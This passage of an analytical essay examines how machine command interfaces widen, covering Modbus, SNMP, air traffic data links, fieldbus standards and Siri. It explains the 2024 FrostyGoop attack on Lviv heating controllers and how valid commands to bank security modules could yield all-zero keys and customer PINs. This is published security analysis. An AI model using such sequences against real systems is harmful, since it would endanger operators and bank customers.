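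The group designing the Internet Printing Protocol planned to send print jobs inside HTTP POST messages. During the IETF's review, Moore, then an area director, suggested giving printing its own port and URL scheme. The group asked HTTP specialists about the consequences in a 1998 message, *Implications of introducing new scheme and port*. The first version, *Internet Printing Protocol/1.0* (Herriot, Butler and colleagues, 1999), was published with only experimental status. According to McDonald, the IETF's steering group discouraged its deployment for two years, until version 1.1 required port 631 and deprecated port 80.

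Those two years were spent on a dispute within a standards body about whether to allow the tunnel, not on getting administrators to open port 631. An advocate of tunnelling could blame the IETF for insisting on a separate port, while McDonald, who favoured dedicated ports, cited the episode as a reason to settle the matter early. Printers still use port 631, so a service can succeed on its own port. But printing mostly happens inside a single network, where there may be no firewall to cross, and a service offered to customers across the internet would have faced more obstacles. The case does not show how much time SOAP's developers saved.

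### Free text between controllers and pilots

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) lets air traffic controllers and pilots exchange typed messages in place of some radio calls. They normally choose from a fixed set of phrases with blanks to fill in, such as "CLIMB TO [level]", and a pilot can answer "WILCO" (will comply) or "UNABLE". The set also includes a free-text element that can hold any text up to 256 characters. The system's designers included this element openly but discourage people from using it.

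The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, recommends in its air traffic management procedures (Document 4444) that controllers and pilots avoid free text to reduce ambiguity and misinterpretation. ICAO recognizes that unusual situations and emergencies may require it, especially if voice communication has failed. An air traffic authority may also approve particular free-text messages for circumstances the standard phrases do not cover, after consulting airlines and other authorities. It must then define each message's purpose and how it should appear on the screen.

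Free text counts as an escape hatch because the system does not restrict its contents, so a controller can use it to send an instruction that has no standard phrase. But it adds much less reach than code 90 does. A PLC carries out a valid UMAS command automatically, whereas a pilot reads a free-text message and can question or refuse it. Controllers can also already say anything by radio, so free text adds few new instructions.

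The main drawback of free text is that it is harder to check. A computer on the ground can easily compare "CLIMB TO [level]" with the clearances of other aircraft, because the altitude occupies a defined part of the message. A typed sentence might omit the altitude or express it in an unexpected way. ICAO's restrictions make sense for this reason, even though the free-text field gives controllers little new power. That power stays limited only while a person reads the message, and software that converted free text directly into autopilot commands would remove the limit.

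## Why a short command list can still permit a great deal

Modbus function code 06 writes one value to one holding register. The specification defines every field of the request, so the code is not an escape hatch, but its effects can still vary greatly with the data in the request. Commands can also be combined to produce effects that none of them has alone.

### One write command, three effects

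Apart from the device address and the error check, a code 06 request has five bytes: one for the function code, two for the register's address and two for the value. In Modbus-IDA's worked example, a client writes the value 3 to register 2 by sending 06 00 01 00 03. (Addresses count from zero, so register 2 has address 1.) The example gives no purpose for register 2 because, under the specification, each manufacturer decides what its registers control.

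Suppose the manufacturer of an invented compressor station assigns the first three registers like this:

| Request | Register | Purpose | Effect of writing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06 00 00 00 03 | 1 | Display page | The panel shows page 3 |
| 06 00 01 00 03 | 2 | Pressure limit, in bar | The compressors cut out at 3 bar |
| 06 00 02 00 03 | 3 | Start signal | Compressor 3 starts |

The three requests differ in a single byte. As with code 90, a filter that reads only function codes cannot distinguish them. It has to check the address too, and whoever writes its rules needs the manufacturer's register list.

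The value matters as much as the address. A request to set the pressure limit to 300 bar is valid Modbus. Before carrying out code 06, a device that follows the specification checks that it supports the code, that the address exists and that the value is between 0 and 65,535. The value check can never fail, because the value is sent in two bytes, which cannot hold any other number. The Modbus error reply "illegal data value" is for malformed requests. Modbus-IDA explains that it does not cover values the application would not expect, since the protocol is "unaware of the significance of any particular value of any particular register". The manufacturer can program a ceiling into the compressor itself, but the Modbus specification does not show whether it has done so.

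With 65,536 possible addresses and as many values, code 06 allows about 4.3 billion different requests. Real devices use far fewer registers, and most changes to most of them are harmless.

Marking data as read-only does not always prevent clients from changing it. Modbus sorts data into four tables, two of which clients can only read. But Modbus-IDA calls it "very common" for a manufacturer to overlay all four on the same memory. On such a device, a client might read a measurement through a read-only table and overwrite it through a writable one.

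Clients had all this reach from the start, so it is not scope creep. The interface widens when someone gives a register a new effect, as the engineers did with the target level at the pumping station. Such a change would appear in the device's register list, if anywhere. The number of public function codes has not changed since 2004, but that is almost no evidence of whether clients can do more to Modbus equipment now than they could then.

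### Actions as side effects in SNMP

The designers of the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which administrators use to monitor and configure network equipment such as routers, deliberately adopted this arrangement. *A Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)* (Case, Fedor and colleagues, 1990) treats everything an administrator might do as reading or changing a variable, so a device needs only two essential operations, get and set.

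"A Simple Network Management Protocol" (RFC 1157) limits administrators to reading and setting variables, partly to keep commands for particular actions out of the protocol, because "the number of such commands is in practice ever-increasing". According to the RFC, administrators would probably lose little. Instead of a reboot command, for example, a device could have a variable for the number of seconds until it reboots. An administrator could then set the variable to 10 to make the device reboot in ten seconds.

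Side effects were therefore part of SNMP's design in 1990. The designers kept the list of commands short and let the list of variables grow instead. Other documents define those variables, and manufacturers can add their own. *Configuring Networks and Devices with Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP)* (MacFaden, 2003) mentions many manufacturers' extensions in which setting a variable starts a file transfer. It also warns against variables whose functions overlap. For example, one standard variable enables or disables a port on a network bridge, while another can put the same port into a test mode. The standards did not define what the first variable should read during a test, so an administrator could understand each variable and still not know what to expect when using both.

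Case and colleagues' design does have a security advantage. A device's owner can choose a subset of variables and make it read-only for a given group of users. The owner can let a monitoring station read all the variables without changing any, and this rule still works when the manufacturer adds more. With a long list of named commands, the owner would have to classify each new command.

Network operators were less happy with the result. In June 2002 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, held a workshop on network management with operators and protocol developers. *Overview of the 2002 IAB Network Management Workshop* (Schoenwaelder, 2003) reports that they found SNMP worked reasonably well for monitoring, but few people used it to configure equipment. Its designers had reduced the number of operations without making it easier to use. Documentation often listed the variables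 without explaining how to use them, like "a list of ingredients without a recipe". Operators thought in terms of tasks, and translating a task into a series of variable changes took serious programming.

The workshop concluded that a better system must support function calls and must base access rules on tasks as well as data. In effect, participants wanted back some of the named commands that SNMP's designers had left out. Access rules are also easier to write for tasks. A manager can understand "may restart this router", but may not know that permission to write to a particular variable allows the same thing.

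Operators configured their equipment by typing text commands. Schoenwaelder reports that access controls on these command lines, if they existed, were often improvised and sometimes insufficient. SNMP's short list of operations had not confined operators to a narrow interface, because they used the wider command line for work that SNMP made difficult. These were the views of 25 invited participants, not a survey of operators in general.

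### The heating outage in Lviv

In January 2024, attackers disrupted the heating in part of Lviv, Ukraine, by sending Modbus commands to a heating company's controllers. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024), who investigated the attack for the industrial security company Dragos, say they believe the attackers used FrostyGoop, the first known malware to cause physical disruption through Modbus. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* is slightly more cautious and calls its use likely.

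FrostyGoop uses three function codes: 03 to read registers, 06 to write one register and 16 to write several. Swales had called codes 03 and 16 the "minimum useful set", and code 16 can do everything that 06 can. Cutting the controllers' command list to Swales's minimum would therefore still have allowed the same writes through code 16.

The commands made the controllers report false measurements. The heating system then ran incorrectly, and customers lost heat in sub-zero temperatures. Graham and colleagues note that holding registers can contain inputs and configuration data as well as outputs, which is presumably how a write could falsify a measurement. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes the commands as legitimate. They were valid messages of the kind the controllers were built to accept.

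The attackers needed more than Modbus, however. They may have entered the company's network nine months earlier through a flaw in a router, and the company had not adequately separated the router, its servers and the controllers. They also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked monitoring functions, so staff could not see what was happening. Ordinary commands could disrupt the heating only after the attackers were able to send messages to the controllers. Modbus then did little to stop them, because its requests do not identify the sender.

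The scale of the outage is uncertain. According to Graham and colleagues, the company's facility supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and repairs took almost two days. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water, and that the company quickly restored service. If the outage reached all the apartment buildings rather than about 600 households, it may have affected dozens of times as many people.

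All three codes used in the attack were in the 1996 table, so the attack is not evidence that Modbus had widened. It shows why filtering by function code offers limited protection. An operator who adjusts heating remotely also needs to write registers, so a filter that blocked codes 06 and 16 would block normal work too. Several of Dragos's alerts instead depend on who is sending. One flags a device outside the plant that writes to a controller inside it, and another flags the first write command to a particular device.

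### Key shares in bank security modules

Combining commands made bank security modules vulnerable. Visa promoted one in the 1980s so that banks could connect their cash machines without trusting each other's staff. The main rule was that no single employee at any bank should learn a customer's PIN. Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, showed that a programmer could break this rule using only valid commands.

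The module and each cash machine needed a shared secret key. To prevent any one person from knowing it, two people each carried part of the key, called a share, to the machine. The machine combined the shares with an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. It gives 0 where the digits are the same and 1 where they differ. With shares of only four digits:

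1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

Someone who knows only the share 1011 has no idea what the key is, because the other share could turn it into any four-digit result.

The bank's programmers were not supposed to see the shares. When the module generated one, it printed the value on a sealed mailer and gave the programmer's software only an encrypted copy. If E(A) stands for share A, encrypted under a master key that stays inside the module, the command for combining shares worked like this:

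E(A), E(B) → E(A ⊕ B)

The module did not check that the two shares were different. A programmer could submit the same one twice:

E(A), E(A) → E(A ⊕ A) = E(0)

Every digit of A matches itself, so the result is a key of all zeroes. The programmer now has an encrypted key whose value he knows, without having decrypted anything.

Another command could encrypt the bank's PIN key under a cash machine's key, so that the machine could check PINs while the network was down. If the machine's key was all zeroes, the programmer could decrypt the PIN key on his own computer and calculate any customer's PIN. The commands for generating shares, combining them and preparing a cash machine to work offline all had legitimate uses and worked as their designers intended.

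Rejecting identical shares would block this particular route, but exclusive-or caused trouble elsewhere too. IBM's later module, the 4758, could import a key in several shares. If one shareholder altered his share by some pattern D, the finished key changed by exactly D:

(A ⊕ D) ⊕ B = (A ⊕ B) ⊕ D

The shareholder still did not know the key, but he could change it in a predictable way. IBM also used exclusive-or to mark each key's type, so he could use the change to pass off one type of key as another. Bond and Anderson concluded that designers who combine keys with an operation like exclusive-or need to check every procedure that depends on it.

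The 4758 had another weakness that more commands could have prevented. It had one command mode for loading the first share of a key and a second for adding any further share. If a bank divided a key among three officials, the first official and either of the others could conspire to load a key of their own choosing, because the second and third officials had the same permission and could do each other's part. Bond and Anderson recommended a separate command for each share, with separate authorization, which would have made the command list longer but allowed each official to do less.

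### Commands added for convenience

Bond and Anderson found a second way to obtain PINs from the Visa module, which depended on a command the designers had included for convenience. The module sorted keys into nine types, each usable only with certain commands. One type, the communications key, protected messages to cash machines against tampering. These messages were not secret, so the designers saw no harm in letting programmers enter a communications key of their choice. Another command re-encrypted communications keys so the bank could send them to machines whose own keys had changed.

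The module treated the PIN key as the same type as a cash machine's key, so a programmer could enter an account number as though it were a communications key and have the module encrypt it under the PIN key. Because a customer's PIN was essentially the account number encrypted under that key, the output was the PIN. A reviewer who considered the convenience command alone would probably have approved it, since it was dangerous only in combination with the re-encryption command and the shared key type.

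In *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, Anderson gave an example from a security module he designed. A bank was moving its customers to longer account numbers and wanted them to keep their PINs, because it feared that new PINs would discourage them from using their credit cards in cash machines. It asked for a command that would take the old account number, the new one and the PIN, and return a correction to store on the card. Anderson supplied it, but warned that it was dangerous and told the bank to remove that version of the software once the job was done.

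The bank needed the command for a single batch job but left it in place. About a year and a half later, one of its programmers realized that he could enter his own account number and the managing director's, along with his own PIN, and work out the director's PIN from the answer. He told his boss. The command was meant for two account numbers belonging to the same customer, but it did not check that they were.

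Restrictions can also fail because they are inconvenient. IBM's first widely documented system of this kind, from 1980, offered restricted key types and one type that could do anything. According to Anderson, customers found the restricted types so confusing that many used the unrestricted one instead. Network operators similarly used a command line instead of SNMP.

The number of commands varied widely between products. Bond and Anderson reported that modules made by Prism had about 25 by default, and that Prism could add extensions for clients who needed them. Anderson put the Visa module at about 60. Bond and Anderson counted about 150 in the standard software for IBM's 4758, although Anderson had said "somewhat over 100" the year before.

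Anderson explained IBM's long list as the result of competition and compatibility. IBM's early equipment did not meet banks' needs, so the Visa module took some of IBM's market, and IBM then added that module's functions to its own product. The 4758 also kept all the functions of IBM's 1980s equipment. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, called this process "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". Bond and Anderson took him to mean that a system tends to become so versatile that its owners can hardly apply least privilege, or even tell which features affect security. Anderson thought customers bought a security module precisely because there were things it could not do, so he was uneasy that IBM advertised its command set as comprehensive.

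The history supports Needham's description better than it supports the word "inevitable". It covers only a few products in one industry, and Prism kept its default command set fairly small, though extensions could widen the interface for the clients who bought them. A programmer could also do damage with a short command list. Producing the all-zero key took one command for making shares and one for combining them, and any module that served cash machines needed similar commands.

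### How many sequences there are to check

A longer command list makes an interface much harder to check. A module with *n* commands has *n*² possible sequences of two commands and *n*³ of three, including those that repeat a command.

| Commands | Sequences of two | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (Prism's default set) | 625 | 15,625 |
| 60 (Visa module) | 3,600 | 216,000 |
| 150 (IBM 4758) | 22,500 | 3,375,000 |

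IBM's list is six times as long as Prism's, but it has 36 times as many pairs and 216 times as many triples.

Most of these sequences are harmless. Often the second command cannot use anything the first produced, for example when a programmer checks the module's status and then generates a key. Sometimes the order makes no difference, so two sequences have the same effect. Key types also prevent many combinations, because a command that requires one type will reject another. The table is therefore not an estimate of how many weaknesses a module has.

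The count matters because showing that a module is safe means ruling out every harmful sequence, while an attacker needs only one. If an engineer spent one minute on each sequence of three commands, Prism's default set would take about six and a half working weeks and IBM's would take 28 years. Each added command also creates more new sequences in a larger set. A twenty-sixth command adds 1,951 sequences of three to Prism's set, whereas one more command adds 67,951 to IBM's. This affects who bears the burden of a wider interface.

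These figures leave out the data given to each command, so the table does not distinguish combining shares A and B, which is the proper use, from using the same command to combine A with itself, which is harmful. Harmful sequences may also be longer than three commands. Anderson asked how a designer could be sure that no "chain of 17 transactions" would leak a key. With 60 commands, there are more than 10³⁰ chains of that length, far too many to test one by one. The problem is greater when the user is an AI agent that chooses its own sequences.

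Switching off unused commands would help a great deal. Anderson estimated that a typical installation might use three or four of the 50 or so commands. Cutting 50 commands to four reduces the number of possible three-command sequences from 125,000 to 64, which an engineer could check in about an hour. An intruder can still use the unused commands unless the owner can disable them.

### Searching by type of data

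A program can avoid testing each sequence of commands individually by tracking what each command does to each type of data. Bond and Anderson used this approach to find the weakness involving communications keys. Their program started with a map of how the Visa module's commands could turn one type of key or data into another. If one command turned type X into type Y, and another turned Y into type Z, the program recorded that a user could get from X to Z. It repeated this until there were no new connections to add, producing what is called the transitive closure. It then searched the combined operations for any that should not have been possible.

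Mapping the connections between key types is far more efficient than listing chains of commands. With nine key types, there are at most 81 connections, however long the chains are. A chain of 17 commands that turned one type of key into another would appear as a single connection.

The method can find only what the map can represent. Bond and Anderson discovered the all-zero key by inspecting the commands themselves. A map of types alone would probably miss it, because combining two shares produces a cash machine key whether or not the shares are identical. A program would also need the rule that A ⊕ A = 0 to find the all-zero key automatically, and would have to account for how values cancel as commands combine them. Bond and Anderson described their formal methods as crude.

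A search also depends on assumptions about how people use the system, and a new command can invalidate them. Bond and Anderson gave the example of an electronic purse, a card that stores money. If customers can use it only to pay merchants online, forged cards are no more worrying than forged magnetic-strip cards. If the operator later lets customers transfer money directly to each other, the usual defences, such as lists of stolen cards, fail and large-scale fraud becomes possible. An engineer who had already approved the command for paying merchants would have to examine the whole system again, even though that command had not changed.

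## Commercial pressure: who gains from a wider interface and who pays

A vendor that adds a command collects the revenue from it, while the equipment's operators bear most of the cost of checking it and most of any harm it causes. Vendors may therefore add more commands than is good for vendors and operators combined. The incentive doesn't prove that they do, and many commands exist because the equipment needs them.

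Commercial pressure here means the prospect of making or losing money by changing an interface or leaving it alone. The other explanation for a wider interface is technical need, as when a variable-speed pump needs a command to set its speed, whoever profits from selling it. The two often coincide. To tell them apart, one can ask whether the vendor would have added a new command even if nobody's income had depended on it.

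### Four sources of pressure

A dated request shows who wanted a command, but it is weak evidence of commercial pressure because customers often ask for things they need. Better evidence would be that existing commands could already do the job, or that the vendor's engineers advised against the new one and the vendor sold it anyway. The command that Anderson supplied, with a warning, for moving bank customers to longer account numbers nearly meets this standard, since the bank could have issued new PINs instead.

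Vendors also tie customers to their own tools. Signs of this include private commands that duplicate public ones, documentation that competitors can't get, and features that work only between one maker's products. In *Fieldbus*, Pinto (1999) predicted that makers of industrial instruments would comply with a shared standard when major customers demanded it, but keep the best performance for their own product families. For example, a Honeywell valve would work with a competitor's control system, but not as well as with Honeywell's own.

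Such arrangements can have a technical defence. In *The One Network*, Rezabek (2008) reported complaints that suppliers kept their control networks proprietary to lock in customers. He also quoted Charlie Piper of Invensys, a supplier, who said its network had to survive several faults at once and used patented technology that was not available commercially. Giving a competitor the full documentation would be one way to test these explanations, though Rezabek describes no such test. If the competitor's equipment performed as well, secrecy had served no technical purpose.

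Rivalry over standards can widen an interface when companies match each other's features. If that is the cause, new features should appear soon after a competitor's, without much demand from users. IBM's adoption of the Visa security module's functions partly fits, although banks had also found IBM's earlier equipment inadequate. EDDL, a language for describing a device so that other makers' control systems can display its data, is a weaker example. It gained tables, graphs and images in 2005. *In the trenches of Fieldbus War II* (Verhappen, 2005) mentions speculation that competition from a rival method had driven these improvements more than users had, but offers no evidence for it. Better graphics also don't necessarily let anyone do more to a device.

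The need to keep old equipment working mostly prevents vendors from narrowing an interface. A vendor keeps an obsolete command because products in the field still use it. Evidence that this was the reason would be a vendor that wanted to drop a command, kept it for existing customers, and removed it once they had stopped using it. Swales's case meets the first two conditions, because he had a low opinion of the Modbus programming commands but refused to disrupt existing products.

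### The dispute over IEC 61158

A fieldbus is a network that connects a plant's controllers to many sensors and actuators over one shared cable. Thomesse (2005), in *Fieldbus technology in industrial automation*, explains that each analogue or on/off signal used to need its own pair of wires, which made cabling expensive to install and hard to change. No standard existed in the early 1980s, so companies and national projects designed their own systems, including FIP in France, P-Net in Denmark and Profibus in Germany. Suppliers with products then pressed for their own systems to become standards.

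The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, began work on a single fieldbus standard in 1985. Its committee hoped to finish by June 1989. The IEC published the specification for cables and signals in 1993, but members could not agree on how devices should exchange messages.

In *Status, Experiences and Trends of Fieldbus Standardisation*, Patz estimated in the mid-1990s that participants in fieldbus standardization had spent more than 50 person-years in meetings alone. He thought the subject was difficult, but also blamed two large consortia and several key players for refusing to compromise. They had invested heavily and saw an enormous market, and the committee's rules made it easy to block a decision. Users had treated standardization as a matter for vendors and for a long time did not really ask for a common system.

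By 1998 the Fieldbus Foundation, a consortium of suppliers, supported the IEC's draft. Profibus International opposed it and preferred a European standard that put three national systems side by side. Under the IEC's rules, the draft needed more than 67% of the participating members in favour and no more than 25% of all votes against. The vote closed on 30 September 1998. According to Control Engineering's *National committees torpedo IEC 61158 in close vote*, 17 of 26 participating members (65%) supported three of the draft's four parts, and 11 of 34 countries (32%) voted against them. The remaining part did slightly worse, so the whole draft failed.

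Supporters then challenged the result. Control Engineering's *Subcommittee revives possibility for IEC 61158 fieldbus standard* reported that in January 1999, members of the responsible subcommittee voted 15 to 9 to recommend discarding six of the "no" votes for lack of valid technical reasons. Four of the six came from participating members. Without the six votes, 17 of 22 participating members (77%) would have been in favour and 5 of 28 votes (18%) against, so the draft would have passed. Profibus International called this manipulation. Sweden abstained, saying that one national committee should not judge another.

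On 15 June 1999 the IEC's Committee of Action essentially upheld the recommendation, but with a compromise. Control Engineering's *IEC 61158 to become standard by year end; may add Profibus* reports that the working group had until mid-October to add at least one more protocol, probably Profibus. If it failed, the original draft would become the standard.

About a month later the main parties signed a memorandum of understanding. Magazin Mehatronika's *Fieldbus ili bojno polje* lists them as the Fieldbus Foundation, Fisher-Rosemount, ControlNet International, Rockwell Automation, the Profibus user organization and Siemens. All six were suppliers or groups that promoted a particular fieldbus.

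That October, the subcommittee rejected a plea from the IEC's technologies director for a single standard. According to *IEC votes for multi-part fieldbus standard*, it put a 4,000-page document containing eight systems to a vote. Of the 29 participating countries, only Canada, France, Russia and Japan voted against. The resulting edition, the IEC's *Digital data communications for measurement and control* (2000), is dated January 2000. Every supplier of a listed system could now advertise the backing of an international standard, but critics complained that users still lacked the single system they wanted.

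#### Was there a technical need for eight systems?

Industries have different requirements. Thomesse notes that a chemical plant may need devices that are safe in a flammable atmosphere, while a rolling mill needs its machines to stay closely synchronized. Profibus International used this argument in *Profibus commits to 'millennium fieldbus'* (1999), saying that users required a variety of fieldbuses. But Thomesse found that the basic functions and services were very similar across industries, so the different requirements could justify several systems but did not require eight incompatible ones.

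The cost of changing existing products is better documented. Mike Bryant of Profibus International criticized the 1998 draft as too generic and partly out of date, and objected that adopting it would mean changing "the silicon that all Profibus products in the field are based on". World Oil's *Fieldbus introduces new concepts in process control* reports that the committee had included all of Profibus's logic in its draft but not the detailed encoding that Profibus products used. If so, the draft could already do what Profibus did, and the remaining obstacle was that existing devices could not decode its messages.

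According to a 2011 handbook from VDE Verlag, fieldbus development was "a uniquely manufacturer-driven affair" and no party would withdraw support for its own product. National votes do not fully fit this account. France supported the single draft in 1998 and opposed the compromise, even though the compromise added WorldFIP, the successor to the French FIP. France may have preferred a single standard or wanted to keep Profibus out.

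#### Eight types and 18 systems

Felser and Sauter (2002), in *The fieldbus war*, count 18 fieldbus systems in the standard that others describe as having eight types. The numbers differ because a type is a set of protocol specifications, and an engineer can assemble more than one working network from it by choosing different options. The IEC calls each complete combination a profile. Its companion standard, the IEC's *Digital data communications for measurement and control* (2003), lists 18 of them:

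| Types in the 2000 standard | Family | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | Foundation Fieldbus | 3 |
| 2 | ControlNet | 2 |
| 3 | Profibus | 3 |
| 4 | P-Net | 2 |
| 6 | SwiftNet | 2 |
| 7 | WorldFIP | 3 |
| 8 | Interbus | 3 |
| **8 types** | **7 families** | **18 profiles** |

Foundation Fieldbus uses Type 1, the IEC's original draft, so its family covers two types. Felser and Sauter wrote a year before the companion standard appeared and presumably counted from drafts.

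The standard kept growing. CENELEC's *CLC/TR 61158-1* (2008), the European edition of its overview, records the addition of types 11 to 20 and the deletion of type 6, SwiftNet, for lack of market relevance. IEC (2019) added types 25 and 26, and IEC (2023) refers to a type 27. If existing equipment keeps old types in the standard, one would expect SwiftNet to be deleted, since few people would have lost anything by its removal.

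None of these numbers is a count of commands. When the IEC put WorldFIP and Profibus in the same standard, a Profibus valve gained no new functions. The dispute is strong evidence that a committee can settle a commercial rivalry by admitting everyone, but it is almost no evidence that rivalry makes a command list grow.

In an early questionnaire, the Instrument Society of America, which worked alongside the IEC, implicitly assumed that a fieldbus needed only two services, read and write. The later requirements also included notifications and synchronization. Thomesse reports that members proposed new requirements at every meeting for a year, and that the contenders pushed for requirements that matched their own designs. He does not record who proposed which service, so some of the additions may have met real needs.

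Some makers also built several protocols into one device. Rezabek mentions a flow transmitter that supported DeviceNet, Profibus, Modbus, HART and a wireless connection. Each protocol is another route the operator must secure, even if they all offer the same functions. Supporting many protocols was expensive for suppliers too. ABB Review (2002) called the multitude of fieldbuses "a major headache" for device makers, while introducing an ABB adapter that would let them sell one version of each product.

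### A model of the gains and losses

An invented example shows how a vendor can profit from adding commands that cost operators more than the vendor gains. An interface starts with 25 commands. Each new command brings the vendor a profit of 80 and exposes operators to an expected loss of 1 for every existing command it can combine with, which in the simplest case is all of them.

The 26th command therefore costs operators 25, for a joint gain of 80 − 25 = 55. The next one yields 54, and so on down to the 80th, which yields 80 − 79 = 1. The total joint gain at that point is:

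55 + 54 + … + 1 = (55 × 56) / 2 = 1,540

The 81st command does as much harm as good, and every later one does more harm than good. The vendor still earns 80 from each, so it has no reason to stop adding commands.

| Commands | Vendor's gain | Operators' loss | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 55 × 80 = 4,400 | 25 + 26 + … + 79 = 2,860 | 1,540 |
| 136 | 111 × 80 = 8,880 | 25 + 26 + … + 135 = 8,880 | 0 |
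| 150 | 125 × 80 = 10,000 | 25 + 26 + … + 149 = 10,875 | −875 |

The starting and final totals are close to those of Prism's default security module and IBM's 4758, but the gains and losses do not come from either product.

Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If each command is also worth 20 to operators, the best total rises to about 100 commands, and the joint result at 150 is a gain of 1,625. If a new command can combine with only half of the existing ones, perhaps because key types block the rest, adding commands remains worthwhile up to about 160, so an interface with 150 would be slightly too narrow. The model also treats all commands as equally risky, but a single escape hatch could harm operators more than dozens of narrow commands.

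Making the vendor liable changes how many commands it adds only if it bears enough of the loss. If it bears the full loss, it gains nothing from the 81st command and stops at 80. If it bears half the loss, it still earns 80 − 74.5 = 5.5 from the 150th command, so it keeps adding commands. It would stop short of 150 only if it bore more than 54% of the loss. Too much liability is also harmful. A vendor that had to pay twice the expected loss would stop at 40 commands, where the joint gain is only 720.

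Well-informed customers could have the same effect as liability. If operators knew what each command would cost them, they would demand a discount of that amount or refuse to buy. But the customer who wants a command may not be the one who pays for it. Suppose ten operators share an interface that already has 100 commands, and the vendor adds another at the request of one of them:

| Party | Gain | Loss | Net |
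|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Operator who asked | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Nine other operators | 0 | 90 | −90 |
| **Total** | **95** | **100** | **−5** |

The vendor and its customer both want the command, even though the group as a whole loses. If the vendor enables it only for the operator who asked, the loss falls from 100 to 10 and the group gains 85 overall. Selling optional extensions, as Prism did, can therefore be better than refusing a request or shipping the command to everyone.

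Adding too many commands is hard to undo once equipment uses them. Suppose the interface has reached 150 commands, most of the expected harm is still to come, and removing a command costs its users 100 in replacement work. The first removal saves operators 149, so it is worth doing. After about 50 removals, removing another command no longer saves more than it costs, so the interface should stay at around 100 commands, although it should never have had more than about 80. The vendor may not remove any, because the savings go to operators.

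### What operators gain

Operators had good reasons to want fieldbuses. A conventional analogue signal carries one value in one direction, such as a pressure reading from a sensor to the control room. The American questionnaire listed seven possible benefits of replacing analogue signals with a fieldbus, including lower installation costs, two-way communication with devices and remote access to measurements. The IEC's list added fewer installation errors and fewer holes through the walls of process vessels.

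Two-way communication considerably widened what a control room could do, since staff could now write to an instrument as well as read it. Operators' wish for cheaper wiring and better information explains this change more convincingly than the suppliers' quarrel does, because all the rival systems offered two-way communication in some form. The change was not scope creep either, because the committees had discussed its purpose openly before agreeing on a design.

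The largest savings may come after installation. David Humphrey, an analyst quoted in Automation World's *Fieldbus Wars, Ten Years Later* (2004), thought fieldbuses helped most with maintenance and operations, long after a plant had opened. In *Fieldbus*, Piggin (2001) expected networks for safety equipment to reduce wiring and let staff find faults quickly. In the foreword to the VDE Verlag handbook, Staffan Dahlström, head of the networking company HMS, credited industrial communication with raising productivity and letting plants predict when equipment would need repair.

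None of the three gave a measured saving, and Dahlström had an interest in the subject. The benefits were evidently not large enough to persuade everyone. Rezabek observed in 2008 that the main digital systems were still in the minority ten years after the first installations. He wrote that some well-staffed plants got good diagnostics from ordinary analogue signals, and that others could not justify replacing a control system that had years of life left.

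Patz argued that a widely accepted open system makes users independent of any one supplier, and that larger markets and competition lower prices. That independence requires a public command list that covers what users need. Otherwise they have to use a vendor's private commands, which are harder for outsiders to check. Adding a public command can therefore be the safer choice, even though it makes the list longer.

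When engineers refuse a direct connection, users may find a riskier way to move the data. Rezabek describes early users of wireless sensors who sent their measurements out to the web and then read them back into the plant's database, because no control engineer at those sites trusted the proposed direct connection. The engineers avoided that connection, but the data took a longer and probably more exposed route. Only measurements travelled this way, and Rezabek reports no resulting harm. A similar workaround for commands would be more dangerous.

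In the model, refusing a command causes no loss. If every refusal instead led to a workaround with an expected loss of 100, adding the command would be the better choice until the interface had about 180 commands. But a vendor can predict a workaround whenever someone opposes a new feature, so the prediction deserves more weight where users have already bypassed the interface, as network operators did with SNMP.

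## How the action interfaces of AI agents have widened

AI companies have often explained publicly why they restricted an agent's interface and, a few years later, why they lifted the restriction. This makes their motives easier to study than Modicon's, because the 1996 Modbus table lists function codes but not the reasons for them. However, the companies' explanations come mostly from product announcements, which are unlikely to include objections from engineers.

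### Siri

Apple opened its voice assistant, Siri, to other companies' apps in 2016 through SiriKit. Every request had to fall into a domain Apple had defined. Microsoft's *SiriKit in Xamarin.iOS*, a guide for developers, lists six: calls, ride booking, workouts, messaging, photo search and payments.

Within each domain, Apple defined the possible actions, called intents, and their parameters. In Apple's *Introducing SiriKit* (2016), a talk for developers, a user asks an invented payment app to send 85 dollars to Buttercup. Siri converts the sentence into a "send payment" intent with a payee and an amount. The app checks each parameter and, if needed, has Siri ask which of three Buttercups the user means. It then confirms that it can make the payment, and makes it. For payments and ride bookings, Siri also asks the user to confirm. SiriKit was an action grammar because it fixed the commands,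 their arguments and the order of the steps.

People can phrase the same request in countless ways, and Apple wanted Siri to be "really consistent across applications within a single domain" and easy for developers to adopt. Apple's software handled the conversation and the app only carried out the result, so each new domain presumably meant more work for Apple, a technical reason to keep the fixed list short. Apple did not present the list as a safety measure.

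The news report *Apple WWDC Showcases App Intents API for Siri Shortcuts* (2022) said that developers had pressed Apple for years to give Siri a bigger part in their products, and that Siri had fewer commands than Amazon's and Google's assistants, for which other companies had built many thousands. That year Apple introduced App Intents, which lets developers define their own actions and make them available to the rest of the system (Apple, *Dive into App Intents*, 2022). The timing is consistent with commercial pressure, but another possible reason is that many apps had functions that SiriKit could not express.

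*SiriKit Is Deprecated*, a blog post by the software company SCAND, reports that Apple formally deprecated SiriKit on June 9, 2026. The same month, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI, a version of Siri that can act across apps and has "even more systemwide app actions". Siri AI may still be more restricted than App Intents as a whole. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer concluded from the documentation that the new Siri accepts only data and actions that fit categories Apple has published. Apple's own sample hiking app fits none of them, so its users could not ask Siri to compare two trails. If the developer is right, any app can define an action, but Apple still decides which kinds of action its AI agent may choose.

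### OpenAI: from ten browsing commands to a mouse and keyboard

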